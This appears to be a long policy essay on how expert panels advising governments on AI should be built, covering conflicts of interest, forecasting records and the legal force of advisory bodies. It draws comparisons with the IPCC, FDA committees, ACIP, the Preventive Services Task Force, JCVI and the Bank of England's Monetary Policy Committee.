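| Governments' role in the text | Nominees comment | Governments appoint the members but don't approve the text | The governor commissioned it but had no formal vote on the text | Governments approve the summary line by line |
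| Shorter reports | Two Key Updates in 2025 | Thematic briefs | None | Special reports, which can take years |
| Clearest influence | Other experts' research agendas | Common starting point for talks in Geneva | Parts of SB 53 | The UN climate convention of 1992 |

The IPCC's pace would be far too slow for AI. A four-year assessment published in December 2026 would have begun within days of ChatGPT's launch. The IPCC addressed about 78,000 review comments on its 2021 report, and this thoroughness is one reason people trust it. It could take so long because the physics of the atmosphere doesn't change between drafts. On one difficult exam for AI models, by contrast, the best score rose from about 26% in August 2025, as the First Key Update recorded, to 45% in the UN's report the following July.

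Line-by-line approval is also slow, but a government that has accepted a sentence about warming in front of all the others can't easily dispute it in negotiations the next year. The process also lets governments remove material that embarrasses them. In 2014 they cut figures grouping countries' emissions by income from one summary, partly because some feared the grouping would be used against them in climate talks. The scientists kept the material in the full report, which far fewer people read.

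For AI, requiring governments to approve summaries by consensus, as the IPCC does, would probably do more harm than good at present. The United States voted against creating the UN panel. Under a consensus rule, it could have held up the July report until the message suited American companies, and China could have done the same for its own. The *International AI Safety Report* has a sensible compromise, in which governments can propose scientific corrections through their nominees but the writers make the final decision. However, governments don't sign the report, so they aren't committed to its findings. If countries ever negotiate a treaty on AI, they may want a short text they have all approved, alongside faster reports written without government control.

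The IPCC also shows how limited a panel's influence can be. Scientists can establish what is happening long before politicians agree on who should pay to stop it. The IPCC's first report in 1990 helped bring about the climate convention two years later, and its 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming persuaded many governments to adopt net-zero targets, but global emissions kept rising for most of that time.

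### Should NeurIPS form a consensus?

Bommasani, the lead writer from California, argued in a 2025 position paper, *NeurIPS Should Lead Scientific Consensus on AI Policy*, that researchers already produced a lot of evidence and had begun to synthesise it, but that no institution formed a consensus about it. He proposed that NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, take on this role, starting with pilot projects that borrow from the IPCC.

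The conference has several strengths. It meets every year, brings together thousands of people from universities and companies in many countries who build and study AI models, and already runs a large peer review system. The UN panel has partly filled the gap since Bommasani wrote, but 40 members appointed by governments can't show what the wider field believes.

He answered two objections. The first is that AI researchers disagree too much, and he replied that this underrates how much they could agree on. He is right about narrow questions. Researchers who argue bitterly about superintelligence could still agree on whether a given safeguard resists a determined attacker, and a precise account of their disagreements would also be useful. The second objection is that policy isn't the business of a research conference. But since 2020 NeurIPS has asked authors to consider the social effects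 of their work, and policymakers will seek technical advice somewhere, often from company lobbyists.

Other objections are harder to answer. Many of the conference's participants work for AI developers, which also sponsor it, so a statement against regulation would look self-interested even if the evidence supported it. People who are skilled at training models don't necessarily know how a law will work. Expert consensus also has a poor record of predicting how fast AI will improve, which is what policymakers most want to know. The UN panel notes that AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, significantly earlier than many experts had predicted. An official consensus on the pace of progress a few years before might have given governments false confidence.

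NeurIPS could reduce these risks by avoiding forecasts and bills at first. In a pilot, it might ask a randomly chosen group of researchers, with their employers disclosed, what existing evidence shows about one specific question, such as whether developers can keep dangerous knowledge out of an openly published model. It could then publish the spread of answers and the main reasons for them. Legislators would also want to know if company employees and academics gave very different answers.

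## Choosing members and handling conflicts of interest

Many AI practitioners work for developers or own shares in them, and many outside researchers hope to work for one. A government that excludes all of these people loses much of the expertise it needs, but if it ignores their interests, it may get the same advice the companies would have given it.

### What practitioners know

Practitioners know how to draw out a model's full ability, a process researchers call elicitation. A model's test score depends on its instructions, its tools and how long it can work. Someone who has tested models recently may notice that a model failed because the tester gave it the wrong tools, while an outsider is more likely to conclude that the model can't do the task.

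They also know how a benchmark, a standard set of test problems, can mislead. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* describes a late-2025 survey about a benchmark of hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best score to reach 33% by the end of 2030, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached it soon after the survey closed. A reader then pointed out that the score came from a set of only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, and earlier models had solved three between them. The improvement was real, but much smaller than five years of progress in a few weeks.

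Benchmark tasks can also be simpler than real work. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* discusses RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills whose tasks give clear feedback and rarely require a model to do several things at once. Real AI research can involve millions of lines of code, so a high score doesn't mean a model could replace a research team.

Knowledge of training runs is the hardest kind to get from outside a developer. Developers typically train a model on a huge body of data, then train it further on examples, graded answers and practice tasks. Staff save copies of the model along the way, and may change the data or the grading when something goes wrong. A person who has worked on a run knows which of these decisions leave a written record, and so what a regulator should ask for. They would also see the problem with requiring tests "when training ends",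 because a developer may keep training a model after its release.

### What practitioners often lack

A good engineer may not know whether an agency has the legal power to impose a rule, what the rule would cost a small company, or whether the office that receives the reports has enough staff to read them. People also learn little from training models about the nurses, pupils or job applicants who will be affected.

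Epoch AI's survey offers some evidence of this gap, because its respondents predicted the technology much better than people's response to it. Of the 421 people who made forecasts for 2025, nearly three-quarters reported some professional or academic experience in AI. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. But they expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, about half the actual $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, roughly three times the real figure. Most had found the survey through social media or a newsletter, so they don't represent all practitioners.

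An advisory body therefore needs other kinds of members. The European Commission's selection rules for the EU's scientific panel mention knowledge of particular industries, fundamental rights and equality, but only "as appropriate". In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has committees of outside experts that advise on new medicines, and by law these must include a consumer representative. The FDA has also appointed patient representatives since 1991.

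Patient and consumer representatives can have conflicts of interest too. In *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) examined 234 FDA meetings between 2013 and 2022. At 38% of them, a patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy group that took money from drug companies. At 11%, the group's donors included the company whose drug was under review. Many of these ties went undisclosed at the meetings. The FDA's disclosure form covers them under the heading "Other Involvements", which takes up about 2% of the form, and the instructions don't mention advocacy groups.

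An AI panel could easily make the same mistake. A campaigner may own no shares in a developer but depend on a donor who does. Ahmed reported that the UN has acknowledged conflicts over its panel's funding. A disclosure form should cover who pays a member's organisation as well as who pays the member.

### Safeguards and what they cost

| Safeguard | How it works | Expertise it costs |
|---|---|---|
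| Ban on employment and contracts | Members can't work for a developer during their term | Everyone now at a developer, and academics who consult for one |
| Public declaration | Members list their interests, and the body publishes the list | Little, though some people won't apply if they have to publish their finances |
| Recusal | Members withdraw from questions that affect their interests | The person who knows a product best may miss the discussion of it |
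| Cooling-off period | Members wait between a company job and a seat on the body, or the reverse | A long wait before joining makes knowledge stale |
| Divestment | Members sell their shares before joining | People with shares that are very valuable or hard to sell |
| Secondment | A company lends an employee to the government | Little, but the employee expects to go back |
| Non-voting industry member | A company employee joins the discussion but has no vote | Little |

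The EU panel combines a ban with public declarations. The ban covers jobs and any contracts that could affect a member's independence, but it doesn't mention shares. Members must instead declare any interest that people could reasonably think compromises them, including relevant facts about close relatives. They have to update the declaration when their circumstances change, and the secretariat publishes it with their CV. The Commission can take conflicts into account when it assigns work.

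This is a sensible compromise because it lets in people who have recently left a developer, but it has gaps. On a plain reading, the ban applies only to the expert's own contracts, so a researcher could sit on the panel while their employer sold testing services to a developer. The rules on independence also don't stop a member from joining a developer the day after their term ends.

Declarations of interest help only if somebody acts on them. In a laboratory experiment published in 2005, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to guess the value of a jar of coins with help from an adviser. Some advisers earned more if the guess was high. Those who had to disclose this gave higher estimates than those who didn't, and the guessers didn't discount the advice enough. Guessing the value of coins is very different from advising a government, but the result is a good reason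 not to rely on disclosure alone.

Recusal works well in medicine because doctors can divide a guideline by treatment. The vice-chair of the group that wrote the *2016 AHA/ACC Guideline on the Management of Patients With Lower Extremity Peripheral Artery Disease* had ownership interests in two companies and research ties to two more. She did not vote on six sections but could vote on the rest. AI policy would be much harder to divide. An OpenAI employee who left the room whenever an advisory panel discussed OpenAI would still have an interest in what the panel decided about Anthropic, and nearly every general rule for frontier models would affect both companies.

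Some bodies make exceptions for people with conflicts when they need their expertise. The FDA has granted waivers to such advisers on the grounds that the interest was too small to matter and that the need for the adviser outweighed it, according to *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development*. Granting a waiver at least makes an official weigh the loss of expertise against the risk of bias. The public should be able to see the result, but Kanter and Mankowitz report that the FDA issues waivers at 27% of meetings for ties that only appear to be conflicts, and has never published them.

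Cooling-off periods before joining a panel do more harm in AI than in most fields, because experts' knowledge dates quickly. A researcher who left Anthropic in December 2025 and waited a year to join a panel would have missed the launches of Fable 5 and both its upgrades. A cooling-off period after serving makes more sense, because it reduces the temptation to go easy on a future employer and lets the panel use members' knowledge while it is fresh. It will discourage some applicants, so it should probably last months rather than years.

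Selling shares removes a direct financial interest, but a developer's employees may hold most of their wealth in its shares. If the company isn't publicly traded, they can usually sell only when it lets them. American law allows most federal officials who must sell shares to postpone the tax on their gains, but excludes "special government employees", a category that includes many part-time advisers. Congress could extend the relief to them fairly cheaply.

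Seconding staff from an AI developer brings in current knowledge quickly, but people whose salary and next promotion depend on that developer will find it hard to criticise. The main American scheme for lending staff to federal agencies covers universities, state governments and non-profit bodies, but not ordinary companies. Britain's AI Security Institute mostly employs people directly for a few years, which costs more but means they have only one employer at a time.

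FDA drug committees have long included non-voting members, but withholding the vote doesn't fully resolve conflicts of interest. The FDA itself regards a member's contribution to the discussion as their main impact, so non-voting members keep a good deal of influence. The law on these committees also calls for an industry representative whom the matter doesn't directly affect. An AI panel would struggle to find one because there are so few frontier developers.

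### Financial ties and votes on drug committees

The best evidence on how financial ties affect advisers comes from the FDA's committees, because members vote on specific questions and disclose their interests. The agency follows their votes in most cases.

*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) examined 15,739 votes cast by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. Members with ties only to the company whose drug was under review had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour as members with no ties. Members who sat on an advisory board for that company alone had 4.97 times the odds. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors did not vote significantly differently from members with no ties.

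An odds ratio is easy to misread. Suppose a member without ties has a 60% chance of voting for a drug. A ratio of 1.49 raises that to about 69%, and a ratio of 4.97 raises it to about 88%. The smaller increase could decide a close vote but would rarely change a lopsided one.

Companies may prefer to hire doctors who already like their drugs, so the payments didn't necessarily change anyone's mind. But a panel full of a company's paid advisers will lean towards the company either way, so the cause of their views matters less to someone choosing members.

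Public Citizen, a consumer group, analysed 221 meetings from 2001 to 2004 and found only a weak relationship between some conflicts and votes. Pink Sheet, a trade publication, reported that excluding the conflicted members would not have changed the outcomes. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (Cooper and Golec, 2019) found a weak link between ties and votes for approval under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict. Under a broader definition, members with ties were significantly less likely to vote for approval.

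Cooper and Golec also found that after Congress passed a law that effectively excluded members with conflicts, members' average expertise fell sharply and votes for approval went up. The law's supporters can't have intended the rise in approval votes, though other changes at the same time may explain some of it. A strict ban on AI developers' staff and consultants would risk a similar loss of expertise, especially since the pool of AI practitioners is probably much smaller than the pool of doctors.

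The finding about members with ties to several companies doesn't transfer well to AI. When a committee votes on one company's drug, an adviser who also works for its rivals has interests on both sides. But when a panel considers a safety rule for every frontier developer, ties to three developers would probably all push a member the same way. The drug evidence is a better guide when a panel judges one model.

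### How well AI experts predict progress

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that AI researchers know the field but lack forecasting expertise, while superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting mostly geopolitical events, lack expertise in AI. It found no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give each group.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute put 172 questions about AI, climate, weapons and disease to 169 specialists and superforecasters. By the time it scored the forecasts, 38 of the questions had known answers. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups badly underestimated AI progress. Across four measures of that progress, specialists had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters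 9.7%.

Over all 38 questions, however, the groups were about equally accurate, and neither beat a simple formula that extended the current trend. The median forecast of the whole group was much more accurate than a typical individual's. Accuracy on these questions was not associated with any particular view of long-term dangers, so a member's success at predicting next year's benchmark scores is not a reason to give extra weight to their view on whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

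The institute now surveys a standing panel of 339 AI experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found only small differences between the predictions of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. The median expert expected the best FrontierMath score to reach 75% by 2030. The best score had reached 94% by September 2026, according to *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

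Todd, a member of that panel, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would solve a major open mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI published its AI's solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. The leaders of AI companies made the closest forecasts, though what they promised within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

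That record is a good reason not to dismiss company leaders as salesmen, but it doesn't make them neutral advisers. Their predictions were mostly informal, so anyone scoring them has some freedom over what to count. They also see models before everyone else, an advantage that a government could partly share through pre-release access. And after 18 months of unusually fast progress, whoever was most optimistic at the start will look like a better forecaster than they may be.

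The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, among people surveyed in both mid-2025 and spring 2026, superforecasters raised their estimate of AI's importance by 2040 about twice as much as experts did. The two groups now nearly agree. A panel should ask both groups for forecasts, use the median, and compare it with a simple extension of the trend. It could also ask AI systems, which by July 2026 roughly matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

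### Regulatory capture and the cost of excluding industry

Regulatory capture happens when an agency comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that this is the normal result of regulation. A few companies have a lot to gain from a rule, while each member of the public has too little at stake to follow the details.

Advisory bodies can be captured without bribery, because experts who have worked at the same companies may share assumptions about which risks are serious and which rules are unreasonable. Financial ties can also influence conclusions. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* notes, for example, that reviews of sugary drinks were five times as likely to report no link with weight gain if their authors had financial ties to the industry. AI may be especially vulnerable because a few rich employers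 hire so many of the specialists. If the White House lets developers set up their own self-regulatory organisation, an option Daws describes, the companies would also have a formal role in writing the standards.

One counterargument is that excluding people from industry can make a panel more dependent on companies. Outsiders have to work from the documents that companies choose to write, and they may not know what is missing. A former employee can point out that a safety report describes the final model but omits a problem that staff saw halfway through training. Without such members, a company could influence the panel by choosing what to disclose, even if none of its staff sat on it.

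This is a strong argument for hearing from insiders but a weak one for giving them votes. It also depends on insiders being able to speak freely, and confidentiality agreements may stop current and former staff from revealing the most useful facts. A company employee on a panel might defend the company's position in detail but be unable to explain the evidence behind it.

It is probably best to give votes only to people without current ties to developers, including some who recently left a developer and some from outside AI. Company engineers would answer the panel's questions, on the record where security allows, and leave before it deliberates. However well its members are chosen, the panel would also need access to models and documents.

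### How a panel should record disagreement

Panel members without conflicts of interest will still disagree, and a single agreed statement can hide how much. Murphy and colleagues asked experts for a range as well as a best guess, so that they could separate each expert's uncertainty about their own forecasts from differences between experts. The uncertainty accounted for 49% of the total variation and the differences for 51%, and a minister who saw only the median would have missed both.

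In one question, they asked experts how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The median answer was 60%, but a quarter of the experts said less than 30% and another quarter said more than 81%. Summarizing this as "moderate confidence" would misrepresent many of their views.

Suppose a panel of 12 has to judge whether a new model could help a beginner make a biological weapon. Members should write down a probability and their reasons before they talk, so that the most famous member doesn't determine the answer. They can revise their figures after the discussion. The panel would then publish the spread of estimates alongside members' relevant ties, and explain where members disagree. For instance, five members may doubt the model's instructions, while the other seven accept them and disagree only about whether the volunteers in a test resembled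 real attackers. Another experiment might settle either point, but the panel should leave the minister to decide how much risk is acceptable.

The panel should also record what evidence would change each side's mind, and return to the question when that evidence arrives. Over a few years, this would show which members tend to be right about which subjects.

It should also publish the exact question. According to comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute had to revise its first report on the expert panel after critics found an error in how it had handled one question. The institute had asked members to predict what the panel itself would say in 2030, which is easy to confuse with asking them what will happen.

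## What happened in other fields when expert advice was given legal force

A minister who is free to ignore a panel's advice may do so, however carefully the panel records its disagreements. Governments have given expert bodies in medicine, transport, climate policy and banking powers ranging from none to making the final decision. The table lists seven of these bodies from the weakest legal power to the strongest.

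| Body | What the law requires after it reaches a view | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|
| Food and Drug Administration (FDA) committees, US | Nothing | The FDA |
| National Transportation Safety Board, US | The transportation secretary must reply within 90 days | The secretary, with reasons |
| Climate Change Committee, UK | Ministers must respond to its yearly report and explain any departure from its advice on emissions limits | Ministers, with reasons |
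| Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), US | Most insurers must cover a vaccine once an official adopts the recommendation | The official, by not adopting it |
| Preventive Services Task Force, US | Most insurers must cover a recommended service after at least a year | The health secretary, by blocking it |
| Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation (JCVI), UK | The health secretary must carry out certain recommendations in England | Nobody, unless the government changes the rule |
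| Monetary Policy Committee, UK | The Bank of England applies the interest rate it sets | The Treasury, in an emergency and with Parliament's approval |

### Advice the agency may ignore

After an FDA advisory committee votes on a medicine, the agency makes its own decision. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang et al., 2019) found that the FDA went against about 22% of recommendations between 2008 and 2015, and did so more often when the committee was split. When they disagreed, the FDA was usually more cautious than its advisers about approving products, but it was less willing to order safety changes.

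Between 2010 and 2021, the FDA went against 12% of its advisory committees' votes on first approvals of prescription drugs (25 of 207), according to *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval and colleagues, 2023). In 20 of those 25 cases, it approved a drug that the committee had voted against. It approved 97% of the drugs with a positive vote and a third of those with a negative one.

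The studies count different kinds of vote over different years, so they don't prove that the FDA became more lenient. Some committees that voted no were advising the agency to wait for further trial results. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* counted only what the FDA did within 12 months of a meeting, so it would leave out an approval granted three years later on better evidence.

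Votes also leave out a lot of what advisers think. *Difficulty With Binary Voting Among FDA Oncology Advisory Committee Members* notes that members of the cancer drug committee vote first and then explain their votes, and that a yes or no may hide their uncertainty. The FDA could therefore follow the discussion closely and still appear to reject the advice.

The best-known clash between the FDA and its advisers concerned aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. In November 2020, none of the 11 voting advisers accepted its one positive trial as the main evidence that it worked. The FDA approved it the following June on the grounds that it cleared a protein from the brain, and three of the advisers resigned. The manufacturer discontinued the drug in 2024. The advisers look right in hindsight, but embarrassing the agency was their only way to make it answer them.

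An agency that doesn't have to follow advice may also ask for it less often. The FDA held 50 drug committee meetings in 2012 and only 18 in 2021. When it approved drugs its advisers had voted against, it usually did so without consulting them again. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of earlier research, interprets the decline in meetings as a sign that the agency is strategic about when it seeks outside views.

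### A duty to reply

The National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes, train collisions and other transport accidents, and recommends ways to prevent the next one. It can't regulate anybody. But when it sends a recommendation to the US transportation secretary, the secretary must by law reply in writing within 90 days, saying whether the department will carry it out in full, in part or not at all. The secretary must give reasons for a refusal, and the public can read the exchange.

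Recipients have acted acceptably on more than 80% of the board's recommendations since 1967, by the board's own count. The 90-day rule can't explain the whole figure, because recipients also include airlines, manufacturers and state governments, most of which have no legal duty to reply. The board's staff examine the wreckage and interview the crew themselves, so their findings are hard to dismiss. The board also grades the responses and may accept a different remedy from the one it asked for.

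Acceptance can also take decades. After a 1969 crash in Connecticut, the board began calling for systems that automatically stop trains before they collide. Railways resisted because of the cost. The government answered the board's letters over the following decades, but Congress did not require the systems until 2008, after 25 people died in a crash near Los Angeles. The railways finished installing them in December 2020.

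Britain's Climate Change Committee has a similar position under a 2008 law. It recommends a limit on the country's emissions for each five-year period, and ministers who choose a different limit must publish their reasons. The committee reports to Parliament on progress every summer, and the government must respond by 15 October.

Ministers set each of the first six limits at the level the committee recommended, although they could have rejected its advice. They have been much slower to adopt the policies needed to meet those limits. In 2024 the committee found credible plans for only a third of the cuts required to reach the 2030 target. A minister can accept a distant target without upsetting many voters, but a new tax or a ban on gas boilers upsets them immediately. Comply or explain therefore seems to work better for a single published number than for the hundreds of smaller decisions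 needed to meet it.

### The American vaccine committee

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), founded in 1964, advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency. It reviews evidence in public, votes, and sends its recommendations to the CDC's director. Under the Affordable Care Act of 2010, most private insurers must cover the vaccines it recommends at no charge to the patient, but only once the director adopts the recommendation. Since 1993 the committee has also decided which vaccines a federal programme buys for children whose families might not be able to afford them.

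For decades, directors adopted nearly everything the committee recommended, so doctors and insurers treated its votes as decisions. In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime anti-vaccine activist, dismissed all 17 members and chose replacements. Kennedy said conflicts of interest had damaged public trust in the committee, but the share of members declaring them had fallen substantially since 2000.

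That September the new panel recommended against giving children under four a combined vaccine for measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox, and postponed a vote on hepatitis B, as Lee (2025) reported in *The Childhood Vaccine Schedule May Soon Change*. It later voted to stop recommending a hepatitis B dose at birth for every baby, leaving the decision to parents and doctors if the mother tested negative. Kevin Ault, a former member, complained that the panel had relied on one study when dozens were available, according to *New ACIP charter could allow RFK Jr. to further restrict vaccine access*, from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. In January 2026 the CDC went further and cut the number of vaccines it recommended for all children from 17 to 11.

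The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. On 16 March 2026, federal judge Brian Murphy ruled that Kennedy had broken the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires balanced membership, and had picked "distinctly unqualified" people. Raymond (2026), in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*, reports that Murphy barred 13 appointees from serving, set aside the new panel's votes and blocked the January cuts. The administration appealed only the ban on the appointees.

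The ruling left the country without a working committee. By October ACIP had cancelled two meetings, and the government argued that it couldn't safely appoint anyone else because the court might block them too. Appeal judges also had doubts about the order. Chief Judge David Barron said the court hadn't explained what gave it authority to bar the appointees.

Meanwhile the administration tried other ways to change vaccine policy. In June Kennedy's department published a new charter that shifted some of the committee's attention from vaccines to alternatives. The department said it was clarifying the committee's advisory role. President Trump also responded to the court defeat with an executive order that recommended fewer vaccines for most children, according to Law360's *Trump Revives Push To Reduce Kids' Vaccine Schedule*. The order can't change the insurance rules, but it may still influence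 parents and doctors.

In IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026), former CDC director Rochelle Walensky listed some of the decisions that nobody had made, including whether to offer babies an extra, early measles dose during the current outbreak and how to update advice on seasonal vaccines. The medical society that owns IDSA Reporter joined the lawsuit. Medical societies have issued their own recommendations, but Jason Goldman, a former president of one of them, called this "a Band-Aid" because they lack the committee's resources. The government is taking nominations for new committee members until 31 December.

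The link to insurance made ACIP's advice far more useful while people trusted the committee. It also gave Kennedy a strong reason to change the membership, since new members could, without a vote in Congress, alter which vaccines millions of people get free. The requirement that the CDC's director adopt the advice offered little protection because the director answers to the health secretary.

### Kennedy v. Braidwood and the power to overrule

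The Preventive Services Task Force has 16 unpaid experts who grade services such as cancer screening and drugs to prevent HIV. An A means high certainty that the net benefit is substantial, and a B means at least moderate certainty that it is moderate. The task force picks a topic, reviews the evidence, publishes a draft for comment and votes. Its grades were only advice until 2010, when the Affordable Care Act required most insurers to cover A and B services without charge. More than 40 services now have one of those grades.

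Braidwood Management, a Texas wellness company that didn't want to cover some of these services for its employees, sued along with several other objectors. They argued that people with so much power needed Senate approval. The Supreme Court rejected this argument by six votes to three in *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management, Inc.* (2025).

Under the US Constitution, anyone who exercises significant federal authority is an "officer". The president must nominate principal officers and the Senate must confirm them. Congress can let a department head appoint inferior officers, but only if a Senate-confirmed official directs and supervises their work. All parties agreed that the task force's members had become officers in 2010, when their grades began to bind insurers, so the case depended on whether a Senate-confirmed official directed and supervised their work.

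The majority found that the health secretary was their boss, for two reasons:

- The secretary appoints the members, and no law restricts their removal, so the secretary can dismiss them at will.
- A new A or B grade doesn't bind insurers for at least a year. During that time the secretary can review it and order that it not take effect.

The secretary can also combine the two powers. If he dislikes a grade, he can ask the task force to reconsider it, replace the members who refuse, and then ask the new members. He can't directly order them to award an A or B, but the Court still considered them his subordinates.

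The same law requires members and their recommendations to be "independent" and, as far as practicable, free of political pressure. A lower court had reasoned that nobody can be both independent and supervised by a politician. The Supreme Court read "independent" mainly as protection from members' outside employers and professional associations. It added that even if the word also meant independence from the secretary, it would apply only while members were writing a recommendation, and he could still review it afterwards. The dissenting judges denied that Congress had given him the power to appoint members.

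The Supreme Court kept the coverage rules in place by confirming how much control the secretary had over the experts (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court's Appointments Clause Ruling Preserves ACA Preventive-Services Coverage Requirements*, 2025). In the United States, experts appointed by a department head can issue recommendations that bind other people, but a Senate-confirmed official must be able to block those recommendations. If Congress wants the experts' decisions to be final, it generally has to have the Senate confirm them too.

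Kennedy's department cancelled the task force's next meeting, due in July 2025. A government shutdown prevented the November meeting, and the department postponed another in March 2026. The task force had not met for a year by 17 September, when Kennedy named eight new members, according to Reuters' *US Health Secretary Kennedy Jr. adds eight new members to key health committee* (2026). He had also removed two of its leaders in May. Reuters describes them as the chair and vice-chair, but *Kennedy appoints 8 new US Preventive Services Task Force members* (Gleeson, 2026) says they were the two vice-chairs.

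Congress exempted the task force from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, so opponents of these appointments can't use the legal argument that worked against Kennedy's vaccine panel, ACIP. The task force has fewer protections against a hostile secretary than ACIP does, even though it has more legal force.

### Vaccine advice that British ministers must carry out

Britain's JCVI can do something neither American committee can. Under regulations made in 2009, England's health secretary must arrange, so far as is reasonably practicable, to carry out a recommendation that meets all of these conditions:

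- It answers a question that the secretary put to the committee.
- It concerns a new national vaccination programme or a change to an existing one.
- It rests on an assessment showing that the vaccination is cost-effective.
- It does not concern vaccines for travel or for people's jobs.

The third condition matters most. The committee has normally used the wider health service's limit, asking whether a vaccine costs less than about £20,000 for each extra year of healthy life it provides. Members judge how well the vaccine works and how many people would fall ill without it, but they don't have to decide the political question of how much the country should pay for a year of healthy life.

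The duty still leaves room for delay. In March 2014 the JCVI recommended a meningitis B vaccine for babies, provided the health service could buy it at a cost-effective price. Ministers and manufacturers took a year to agree on a price, and vaccinations began in September 2015. Over the next three years, cases among eligible babies were about 75% lower than expected. The drop shows that the vaccine worked, but a government with no legal duty might also have bought it. The wait was longer for the chickenpox vaccine, which the JCVI recommended for all children in November 2023. Vaccinations began in January 2026.

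The committee has also recognised when a decision depended on factors it does not assess. In September 2021 it judged that the health benefit of Covid-19 vaccination for healthy 12- to 15-year-olds was too small to recommend a universal programme. It suggested that ministers ask the country's chief medical officers about wider effects, including missed schooling. The officers recommended vaccination ten days later, and ministers went ahead with the programme.

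Ministers keep some control because only advice they request can trigger the duty. But they can't simply reject requested advice that meets the conditions. American law would be unlikely to allow such a duty for a committee appointed by a department head, because no Senate-confirmed official could block its recommendations.

### The Monetary Policy Committee

Until 1997 Britain's chancellor of the exchequer, a politician, set interest rates and could cut them before an election. Since then a committee at the Bank of England has set them. Its nine members are the governor, four other senior Bank staff and four outsiders whom the chancellor appoints, and each has one vote. The Bank publishes the decision, the minutes and each member's vote, all on the same day.

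The law requires the committee to keep prices stable and, subject to that, to support the government's economic policy. The government decides what "stable" means, and its target has been 2% inflation since December 2003. If inflation is more than one percentage point above or below the target, the governor must write an open letter to the chancellor explaining why and what the committee will do about it.

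The UK Treasury can take control of interest rates from the Bank of England if the public interest and "extreme economic circumstances" require it. It must lay an order before Parliament, and the order lapses after 28 days unless both houses approve it. No government has used this power. Investors would take its use as a sign that the government no longer trusted its central bank, so ministers are unlikely to use it over an ordinary disagreement.

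For nearly ten years, until April 2007, inflation stayed close enough to the target that no governor had to write a letter. But it reached 11.1% in October 2022, after the pandemic and a jump in energy prices. Most rich countries had a similar problem, which suggests that British mistakes were only part of the cause. Critics argue that the committee raised rates too late. In 2024, a review by Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank, found that some of the committee's forecasting software was badly out of date.

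### When binding power has worked

The JCVI and the Monetary Policy Committee have the greatest legal power of the seven, and each has kept it for well over a decade without a serious attempt by ministers to remove it. Both answer a narrow question. Politicians had already made most of the value judgments by choosing a price for a year of health or a target rate of inflation. Anyone can check the experts' work against that measure, and the government has some way to avoid a result it finds unacceptable.

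Governments are probably more willing to let experts decide a question when it already has a clear, numerical answer. The good record may therefore be due more to the kind of question than to the experts' legal power. Nobody can test this by giving the JCVI's powers to the Climate Change Committee, whose advice on home heating or farming involves far more choices about who should pay.

The Preventive Services Task Force is the hardest case for the theory. It had a narrow question, a published grading system and an official who could overrule it, and the arrangement worked reasonably well for 15 years before the task force stopped meeting. The official who could overrule it also appointed its members, and he could get his way by cancelling a meeting, which draws much less attention than rejecting a recommendation for cancer screening. By contrast, the British Treasury would have to defend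 its override in Parliament within a month. An override seems to protect a body only when using it is public and politically risky, and when the person who holds it can't remove the members instead.

These conditions also don't guarantee good decisions. The Monetary Policy Committee met all of them in 2022, and inflation still rose nine percentage points above its target. But the published votes showed which members had wanted to raise rates sooner, and the chancellor could ask for an explanation without taking over the committee's decisions. When the FDA ignores an adviser's warning, there is much less public accounting afterwards.

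The transport safety board is a counterexample, because it has achieved a lot with a broad remit and no binding power. It investigates what went wrong in each accident, which could be a cracked bolt, a tired pilot or a weak regulator. Its influence comes largely from doing its own investigations. Binding power may add little in ordinary cases if an advisory body has access to the evidence and somebody must respond publicly to its advice. But the lack of binding power mattered a great deal on the railways, where the remedy was expensive and the companies fought it.

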